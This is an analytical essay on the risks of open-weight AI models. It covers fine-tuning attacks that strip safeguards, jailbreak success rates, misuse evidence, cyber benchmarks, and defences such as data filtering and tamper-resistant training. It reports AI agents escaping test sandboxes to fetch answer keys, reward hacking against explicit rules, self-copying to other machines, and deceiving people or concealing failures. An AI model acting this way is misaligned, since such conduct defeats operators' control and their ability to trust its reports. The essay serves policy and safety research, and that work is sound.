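Closed models have some of the same weaknesses. Sirisha Rambhatla, who worked on TamperBench, acknowledges in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the problem may not be unique to open models. Casper and colleagues note that prompts can get around the safeguards of both kinds, and that several of the best-known tampering experiments used closed providers' fine-tuning services. If attackers can bypass or remove a closed model's refusals, keeping its weights private might seem to achieve little.

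Once one person removes an open model's safeguards, others can download the altered copy for free. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A jailbreak for a closed model can also spread for free, but it works only until the provider blocks it.

Attackers may not even need to alter the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their comparison doesn't separate the effect of openness from the quality of each developer's safeguards. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 to refuse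 more reliably before publishing it, and a closed model with careless safeguards might have done just as badly. The cost of removing the safeguards is better evidence about openness, since better refusals would not stop someone from training them away.

Closed providers also have a chance to detect an attack, because their records include failed attempts, and they can close an attacker's account after a series of them. Someone who has the weights can keep trying without the developer seeing any of the attempts. Detection is far from perfect. Providers have blocked legitimate security work by Hugging Face, and real attacks can get through. Hossain and colleagues describe research in which attackers disguised harmful training data so that it passed the checks on a fine-tuning service. But the altered model is still on the provider's servers, where the provider can test, retrain or delete it.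 The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this to a copy that someone else has downloaded.

Open and closed models differ most in how well they can be repaired, because a weakness in an open-weight model lasts as long as people keep that version. A closed provider has this advantage only if it uses its control over the model. A company that keeps few records and responds slowly to reports may protect the public little better than an open release would, although it can still improve later.

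### When the model itself misbehaves

Many of the same protections also help when the model, not the user, is at fault. A provider that monitors its agents can notice when they ignore instructions, then fix the model for everyone or take it offline. Once the weights are released, each operator has to do this for its own copy.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In early August the security firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi had left its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. Frontier had built the sandbox using UK AISI's test software and was testing the model's defensive skills in it. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) explains that a configuration error had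 left the sandbox's outgoing internet connection open. Kimi explored its surroundings and found that it could reach GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It downloaded the answer key from there and read the solution.

*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frontier blamed a leak in the sandbox, while the UK institute said that users are responsible for configuring it. Whoever was at fault, Kimi did not have to break through anything. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, nevertheless told Bloomberg that Kimi's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model" (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026). The incident is weak evidence for that. Kimi attacked nobody, and the British and American institutes had found it well below the newest leading models at hacking. The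 incident does show that Kimi will take a shortcut its testers did not intend.

Closed models take such shortcuts too. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK institute found that every model it tested on hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also escaped test environments that summer and hacked outside organisations, which is far more serious than copying an answer key. So we can't justify keeping weights private by claiming that closed models behave better.

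Releasing a model's weights limits what its developer can do about problems found later. Some of the American models were unreleased, so their developers could still change them before the public used them. The others were running with safeguards that testers had deliberately lowered, and their developers could keep the normal safeguards on for customers. Kimi K3's weights were already public. Moonshot can train later models not to search for answer keys, but anyone who has built an agent on K3 has to learn about the problem and deal with it, or move to another model.

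GLM-5.3's fault was clearer, because it broke an explicit rule. The security firm Irregular told it not to output code that it remembered from training, but it repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and used it to reach correct answers, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular called this a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by ignoring a condition of the task. In another set of tests, where no rule forbade it, remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code.

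Copying code is harmless in itself, but a company that lets an agent work on its network relies on the agent to obey instructions such as leaving the payroll system alone. A test that checks only whether the answer is correct would miss this sort of disobedience, and training that rewards such answers could make it worse. Irregular therefore advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its actions. A closed provider could do much of this once for all its customers, whereas every operator of GLM-5.3 has to do it, and a small firm may not know that it should.

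Casper and colleagues describe how an open-weight model may pass through several organisations in different countries, each of which modifies it. Any of them can introduce a harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. If an agent built on the model then does damage, it may be hard to establish who caused the fault and who should fix it.

So far, the reports about Chinese models mostly describe disobedience. By September 2026 Reuters had identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. It found no evidence that any had independently escaped its operators' control, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Reuters presumably didn't count Kimi's access to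 GitHub as an escape because the testers had left the connection open.

When an open-weight model has a fault, its operators can switch off their own copy without asking anyone, inspect its activations, and try to fine-tune the fault away. They can do this even if the developer goes out of business or denies that there is a problem. These advantages help only when the operator notices the fault and wants to stop it.

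It would also do little about an agent that spread to machines without their owners' knowledge. An agent that runs on a closed model needs the provider's servers for every step, so the provider can stop it by cutting off its access, unless someone has stolen the weights. An agent with its own copy of an open-weight model needs only a powerful enough computer. Qwen3.6-27B has already copied itself to other machines in tests. If such an agent spread outside a test, people would have to find and clear each machine, because no one, including Alibaba, could switch off every copy.

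## How much harm do open-weight models add?

A missing safeguard adds harm only if someone takes advantage of it and does damage they could not have done otherwise. Any estimate of this marginal risk therefore needs a baseline, such as an older open model, a closed model with its safeguards on, or no AI at all.

The evidence consists of recorded misuse, tests of what models can do, and forecasts, all of which are easy to overinterpret. A test in which a model breaks into a simulated network demonstrates a capability but no actual harm. A shortage of recorded attacks may only mean that nobody was in a position to see them.

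### Abuse imagery

The clearest record of actual misuse concerns image generators. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a single month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that looked most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The foundation warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make as many images as they liked offline, where nobody would detect it. Casper and colleagues found that altered open-weight generators have become the usual tools for making such images, which suggests that the warning was right.

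Without open image models, an offender could have edited photographs by hand, which is slow and takes skill. He could also have tried a commercial generator, but a filter might have blocked the request and the provider might have reported him to the police. Neither method would have let him produce so many images in private, so open weights probably account for a large part of this material. The foundation's count covers one forum for one month and can't show how much abuse imagery the same people would have made or shared by other means.

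These are image generators, however, and almost none of the alignment research described so far used one. A developer could withhold such a model, or remove the sexual material from its training data, with very little effect on the study of misalignment. The conflict between supporting research and preventing misuse mainly concerns language models, for which much less harm has been documented.

### Cyberattacks and fraud

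A few reports connect open language models or open-source AI agents with real attacks. According to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), attackers have reportedly installed and used an open-weight model on hijacked cloud computers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which the security firm Dream found open-source AI agents at work. An agent's software can be open source while the model behind it is closed, so this attack may not have involved open weights. The Russian-language forum posts covered in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) only discuss misusing GLM-5.2.

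Attacks with closed models are better documented. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security commentator joshuasaxe181906 points to two reports from Anthropic, one of criminal hacking and one of a cyber-espionage campaign, in which the attackers used Claude to run much of the operation.

Misuse of closed models is easier to detect, so the known cases don't show that attackers prefer them. Anthropic could write those accounts because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. Z.ai has no such records for private copies of GLM-5.2, and investigators who recover malicious code from a victim's computer often can't tell which model wrote it. The hijacked cloud computers may have been discovered only because they belonged to someone else. The small number of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that open models do little harm, though it isn't evidence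 that they do a lot.

Fraud is even harder to trace. Bengio and colleagues found good documentation of AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are. A fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it. The choice of model hardly matters for a single email, since a closed chatbot will polish any letter that looks innocent. An open model probably helps more when a gang wants to send thousands of tailored messages without a provider noticing the volume.

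### OpenAI's worst-case test

Since a release is permanent, a developer would want to know in advance how dangerous attackers could make the model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its own researchers tried to find out by retraining the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then testing the result. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this procedure malicious fine-tuning.

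For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats. They trained gpt-oss on these with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, and let it browse the web while it worked on them. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text.

OpenAI then compared the retrained versions of gpt-oss with the best closed models to judge how dangerous gpt-oss could become in absolute terms. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger protections, in both biology and hacking. To judge what the release would add, the researchers also compared gpt-oss with the open models people could already download. They concluded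 that it might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, but would not substantially advance it. Both results contributed to the decision to publish.

Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon in August 2025 could thus have retrained another open model and got almost as much help from it. That is a fairly strong argument for releasing gpt-oss in particular. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss more severely than Meta and Alibaba seem to have tested their models, and few attackers have OpenAI's expertise or computing power.

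The study's method has two limits. The researchers measured the most capability they could get out of gpt-oss with the training methods and tools of 2025, and someone may get more out of the same weights later. Their tests also covered only the model's knowledge and planning ability. A person would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, so a high score wouldn't prove that a novice could make a weapon, though it would be a good reason not to release the weights.

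### Biology since gpt-oss

Open models have since moved well beyond o3. CAISI, the American testing centre, rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger still. The comparison with o3 that was reassuring about gpt-oss therefore doesn't apply to these models.

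Developers have become less confident that their models are safe. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help developing biological weapons. A company that gets this result for a closed model can add safeguards and still sell access. The developer of an open-weight model could add the same safeguards, but attackers could strip them out.

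Overall ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, since a model can improve at programming without learning anything about viruses. The autumn tests of GLM-5.3 measured hacking ability, and the UK's AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. So the evidence that newer open models add biological risk is indirect. But OpenAI's conclusion covered only gpt-oss and the open models of August 2025. The developers of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to repeat the exercise on their own models to support the same claim.

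### Tests of GLM-5.3

Hacking is easier to test because a computer can check whether an attack works. In September and October 2026, the American and Japanese governments' testing bodies, Anthropic, and the security firm Irregular published results for GLM-5.3.

Japan's AI Safety Institute used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the model tries to write code that exploits the flaw. A grading program runs the code and awards up to 16 points, depending on how much control the code gives an attacker. The institute allowed each model one attempt per task.

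GLM-5.3 looked almost harmless in the institute's first test, largely because it submitted nothing for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. It averaged 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. After finding the missing submissions in the logs, the institute's staff changed three settings in the testing software that affected how the model used its reasoning and whether it could see its earlier reasoning as it worked. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, included for comparison, scored 5.22.

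The difference between the two results is a reason to be cautious about every low score in this field, because the weights were the same in both tests. A less careful tester would have published the first result. An attacker who has the weights can adjust the set-up as often as he likes, and the institute cautions that a failure under one set of conditions doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. The institute had concluded on 2 October, from tests of GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent, and it published the results for GLM-5.3 four weeks later.

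Other testers got similar scores on the same tasks. Z.ai had reported about 8.70 points and CAISI about 9.8, although CAISI gave the model three attempts at each task and counted the best. According to AsiaOne, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's estimate of the gap was longer, at six to seven months.

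In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a software flaw in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, a model that Anthropic had kept from the general public because of its hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues, who did the analysis for Anthropic, concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors".

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it benefits if customers and governments see open rivals as dangerous. But the evidence for the model's ability doesn't come only from Anthropic, since CAISI and the Japanese institute also found a large advance over earlier open models. The claim about what malicious actors gain deserves more caution because it is a judgement. Comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos can't settle it, since most attackers wouldn't have used Mythos if GLM-5.3 were unavailable.

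Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. Each required the model to plan and complete several dependent steps in a simulated network. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had found no successes in such scenarios for the earlier model. "At least once" is a generous standard, since one success in many attempts is enough.

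The main results, with the closest available baselines, were:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score, Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52.1% | 21.0% | 32.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| ExploitBench tasks at the highest level, same test | 8 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 1 of 41 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Attempts producing a working attack, Anthropic | 12% | not reported | 14% (Mythos) |
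| Multi-stage scenarios completed at least once, Irregular | 3 of 13 | none | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, similar but not identical tests) |

GLM-5.3 is close to some strong closed models at writing a single exploit but far behind the best ones at completing a long attack. Irregular saw the same progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3. The longer lag on long attacks fits the pattern on ordinary work, where open models also do worst on very long tasks.

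Even on single exploits, the gap between open-weight and closed models depends on which closed model is used for comparison. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to Z.ai's own figures in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On another test with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

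### From a test score to an attack

ExploitBench runs V8 without the further protections that surround it in a real browser, so code that takes control of V8 in the test would not by itself take over someone's computer. The flaws are also already known, so Chrome's developers have had a chance to fix them, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included information about them. The Japanese institute could not tell whether the model had worked out its exploits or reproduced parts of them from memorized material. Memorization is a serious possibility, because Irregular found that memorized code contributed to most of the successful bug-finding runs it examined.

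Whether GLM-5.3 remembered an exploit or worked it out may not matter much to an attacker, since a remembered exploit is enough to break into a company that hasn't updated its browsers. It matters more to anyone who wants to know whether the model can find and exploit flaws that nobody knows about. That ability would be more dangerous because no update exists for those flaws.

Tests on simulated networks also leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. UK AISI's main simulated network has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which the institute estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. The network has a way in by design, nobody defends it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps.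 GLM-5.2 had reached step 11. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. There are many such businesses, but the finding doesn't extend to a well-defended bank.

How much GLM-5.3 adds depends on what the attacker could use instead. Here the people who might misuse it differ a great deal:

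- A skilled hacking team could already find and exploit many flaws without it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can find many of the same bugs as Mythos without any such model. For this team GLM-5.3 mostly saves time.
- A less skilled criminal could have used GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Kimi K3 never achieved complete control in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while GLM-5.3 did so in seven in the Japanese test, so he gains abilities he did not have.
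- Someone using a public closed model could get a comparable or better one. But he would have to defeat its safeguards and hope that the provider didn't notice.

The second person is the main reason to worry about GLM-5.3. A state intelligence service has other options, and a complete beginner may not be able to run the model or know what to do with its output. It is hard to say how many people fall in between. None of these tests gave ordinary criminals a model and measured how much more they could do with it.

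Cost does little to deter attackers. The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 through all 41 tasks would take about 74 hours and cost $679, or about $17 per task. The UK's AISI put the cost of a long run on its simulated network at $46 for GLM-5.2, $85 for comparable Claude models, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are charges for using a hosted copy, and an attacker who ran an open-weight model on hijacked computers would pay nothing.

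### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own software. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also published a list of 2,436 flaws it had identified in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan code for maintainers of such projects. Software companies and hospitals worldwide rely on Linux, so fixing a real flaw there protects far more people than use GLM-5.3.

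By 18 August Z.ai had disclosed the details of only 53 of these flaws, and outside partners had submitted many of them, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai may be following good practice, since it is normal to let maintainers fix a flaw before describing it in public. But until it discloses more, outsiders can't check how many of the 2,436 are real and serious. In one research project that noze cites, people sorted through 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, do much of this sorting.

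Z.ai compiled its list before it released the weights, so this benefit did not depend on the release. Closed models have produced similar benefits. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview and says they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. For large searches of widely used code, defenders do best when they have a capable model before attackers do, and a public release gives it to both at the same time.

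Public weights help more with work that has to stay in-house. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes companies using open-weight models to review code, sort through reported flaws and investigate incidents. Many companies are reluctant to send logs and unpublished flaw reports to an outside provider because they would help an attacker.

Open models are also useful when a provider's safeguards block legitimate work. The best-documented example is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in. A provider can approve a company for special access, but a company seldom knows before an attack that it will need it. An open model already on the company's machines needs no approval. One case can't show how often closed models refuse legitimate security work, or how much damage the delays cause.

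Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests that security teams could also use results from tests like its own to decide which flaws to fix first. A team usually has far more flaws than it can fix at once, so it ranks them by how severe each one is, whether attackers are known to be using it, and how likely attackers are to start. The test results would add whether a particular AI model can exploit the flaw, which these criteria don't cover. When a new model succeeds at a task, the team would first confirm from the logs which weakness the model actually used. It would then check whether the company runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach it and whether the latest fix is in place, and move the flaw up the list if necessary.

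Anyone can run such tests on an open model and know that attackers have the same weights. With a closed model, the safeguards or the model itself may change after the test. The institute hasn't yet checked whether its method leads to better decisions, and it warns companies not to postpone a fix just because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

Z.ai's results are somewhat encouraging for defenders. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which Axios describes as a test of finding known flaws, just ahead of Mythos 5's 83.8%, but it was clearly behind at building exploits. Defenders can fix a flaw once they find it, while attackers must also build a working exploit, so releasing open models would favour defence if they stayed better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. But noze argues that CyberGym doesn't really measure finding new flaws, and GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 at writing exploits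 suggests that any advantage for defenders won't last. Finding a flaw also protects people only once they install the fix, which takes many organisations months.

### Forecasts

Much of the concern about open models is about attacks that have not happened. The commentator joshuasaxe181906 argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so a tool that helps a little with everything could change their business more than one that is very good at writing exploits. He expects criminals to manage teams of AI agents that do most of the work of an attack, on private machines where no provider can see them. His argument was probably premature for GLM-5.2, the model he was writing about, which completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. GLM-5.3 later completed three.

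The UK's AISI was more reluctant to predict. In its analysis of GLM-5.2, it noted that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, and said its results could not show whether open models would follow. By the end of September, GLM-5.3 scored almost as high as Mythos on Anthropic's test. That test covers only one skill, and GLM-5.3 is still much weaker at long attacks. Even so, a summer forecast that open models would need a year to get this far would have been wrong.

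A commentary in Lawfare extrapolates the trend and argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their own computer. It argues that dangerous models can't be kept from criminals, so governments should instead improve the security of public and private computer systems. The advice to improve security is sound whether or not the forecast is right. But delaying criminals' access can still be useful, even if the delay is temporary. AISI regards the months between the release of a closed model and that of an equivalent open one as time for defenders to prepare, and a hospital that replaces an old system in that time is safer when the open model arrives.

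There are also reasons to distrust alarming forecasts. By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had found little sign of the misuse it feared. That is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, because open models can now do things that GPT-2 could not. But it does show that people can misjudge how soon a new ability will lead to harm, since attackers also need a motive and often have easier methods.

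Forecasters could at least make their claims easier to check. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, co-written by Stephen Casper (of Casper and colleagues), examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major attack of this kind. Even if all nine came true, we still wouldn't know how many attacks a different release policy would have prevented.

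## Can safeguards survive release without blocking research?

Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training leaves a model's knowledge largely in place. A model trained to refuse to explain how to make a virus more infectious may still contain the answer, and a little fine-tuning can make the model produce it. A lasting safeguard has to remove the knowledge or make it hard to recover.

Developers can try to build safeguards that survive release either before or after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Before pretraining, they can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Afterwards, they can use unlearning, which is meant to make a finished model forget such material, or tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make later fine-tuning fail. Which method works matters to alignment researchers because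 they retrain open models too, and a safeguard that stopped all retraining would stop much of the research that open weights make possible.

### Deep Ignorance

The most thorough public test of filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, and varied what the training data contained. They wanted to remove biology that would help someone make a biological weapon. As a harmless stand-in for real weapons instructions, they used scientific documents on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, along with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on the same subjects.

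The filter has two stages. In the first, a simple program searches every training document for key terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model extracted from 24,453 of the scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 91% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, checks the remaining documents and discards those that resemble the target material. A news story about a hospital outbreak might contain several of the terms, but the classifier should recognise it as harmless and keep it.

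The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model. This share would be even smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model.

The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Its strongest filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A weaker filter used the classifier only in the last part of training, where it reduced the share of deleted documents from 9.36% to 4.96%.

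Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gets 46% of questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so scores can overstate what a model has learned. The team therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and their scores on subjects unrelated to biology did not fall.

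O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore any of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on dangerous subjects.

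Withstanding ten thousand steps is a good result for this field, but it would not delay a determined attacker for long, since the attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run a few thousand more, and Casper and colleagues think an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Getting the data may be a bigger obstacle. WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and real weapons material would probably be harder to collect, because an attacker would have to know which documents matter. Nobody has measured how good an attacker's data needs to be.

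### When the information is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper, and the filtered models answered well with the abstract in the prompt. An attacker may therefore be able to get around the filter by giving the model a textbook or a search tool, without retraining it.

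The team replies that someone who can search for the dangerous information could read it without the model's help. That is true of a single fact, but a person planning an attack also has to know what to look for and how to combine the results. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for answers in their field better than novices do, so a model ignorant of biology might also search badly. As far as they know, no one has tested this directly in large models. The question matters more now that agents routinely search the web.

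Circuit breaking did better here because it made the models worse at using dangerous material in the prompt. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract, every combination of defences failed.

They also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had another model rewrite the scientific documents to include errors, then added the rewritten versions to the training data. But this often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The team suspects the rewritten documents still taught the models enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better.

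### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI got less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It reused a filter for weapons-related text from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets to about half their usual size. To measure the effect of the cut, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full biology datasets. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

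The two results are compatible because the teams removed very different amounts. If 200 documents explain a laboratory technique, halving the data still leaves 100, and a capable model may need only a few. O'Brien and colleagues tried to delete all such documents. Their models also differed only in their data and safeguards, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many other ways. OpenAI's comparison is evidence that halving the biology data achieves little, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of removing nearly all of it. OpenAI also concluded, more hopefully, that if half the biology text made no difference, an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more.

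Outsiders can't easily find out which kind of filtering a developer has used. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A developer who says a model's data was "filtered" may therefore have used filtering similar to that in Deep Ignorance or to that in gpt-oss.

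The other difference is size. A model with 6.9 billion weights is much smaller than the leading open-weight models, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew, though the largest model tested had only 1.8 billion weights. Models that small know too little about weapons for a useful test, so Rathi and Radford filtered out medical content instead, while trying to keep the rest of biology.

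Their method removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about cheese mentions a disease, a document filter has to keep or discard the entire article, while a token filter can hide the few words about the disease and let the model learn from the rest. A model trained on unfiltered data would need only 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

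Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method. Restoring the largest model's medical knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after token filtering as after RMU. But larger models of every kind needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training, so the trend with size isn't entirely reassuring.

Rathi and Radford's filter depended on open weights. To find medical tokens, they used the sparse autoencoders in Gemma Scope, an interpretability tool built on an open model, and picked out about 600 features that respond to medical text. They then used the labelled tokens to train a classifier that needed little enough compute to run on a whole training set. Developers of other open models could use the resulting filter as a safeguard.

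### Knowledge, tendencies and hacking

Filtering training data works best for removing specialised knowledge. Relatively few documents describe a particular laboratory protocol, and a model can't work it out from unrelated text, so deleting those documents can keep the model from learning it. Filtering works less well on tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime, which don't depend on precise facts. A model can pick these up from many ordinary conversations and stories, and a user can bring them back with a few examples.

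O'Brien and colleagues offer this distinction as a hypothesis to explain why other teams had disappointing results when they filtered out toxic text. Those teams' filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse in order to reject it. O'Brien and colleagues tested one of these sets of models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between complex harmful behaviour, such as help with weapons, and simple behaviour, such as offensive text. However, Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering failed for some specialised scientific topics, and conclude that its effects seem to last when developers remove an entire domain.

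If the distinction is right, developers probably can't prevent misalignment by deleting stories about villains. Hostility is a tendency, and when the Bonn team searched web documents, it found that many kinds of text activate the features behind that tendency.

Hacking is a harder case because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Someone who can find a memory error to fix it can usually find one to exploit it, since both require the same knowledge of how programs work. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding ability is among the most valuable things a model can offer, so developers also have little commercial reason to filter out this knowledge. A filter could still remove published exploit code, which might have weakened GLM-5.3 somewhat, since it often relied on memorized code in Irregular's tests. But a good programmer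 can write new exploits, and an agent with web access can look up old ones.

So filtering protects best against biological misuse, where the evidence that current open models add risk is still indirect, and least against cyberattacks, where tests have already shown large advances in what open models can do. Filtering also has to happen before training. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)*, a survey of interpretability research, points out that it requires large datasets, a lot of computation and control of the training process, so in practice only the original developer can do it. No one can filter GLM-5.3 now, and an attacker who finds that a new model lacks certain knowledge can go back to an older one. A filter therefore reduces harm mainly when the new model would otherwise have been much more useful to attackers than existing open models.

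### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers can instead try to make a finished model resist retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains the model against simulated attackers.

They first apply an ordinary unlearning method, which hides the dangerous knowledge but doesn't protect it from fine-tuning. Training then proceeds in rounds. In each round, the program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It measures how much the attack achieved, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. At the same time, it penalises changes that damage the model's ordinary abilities. The method looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

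λ₁ × average of H(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, H measures how far the attack succeeded, and the average covers several kinds of attack. R measures the damage to ordinary abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues used λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1.

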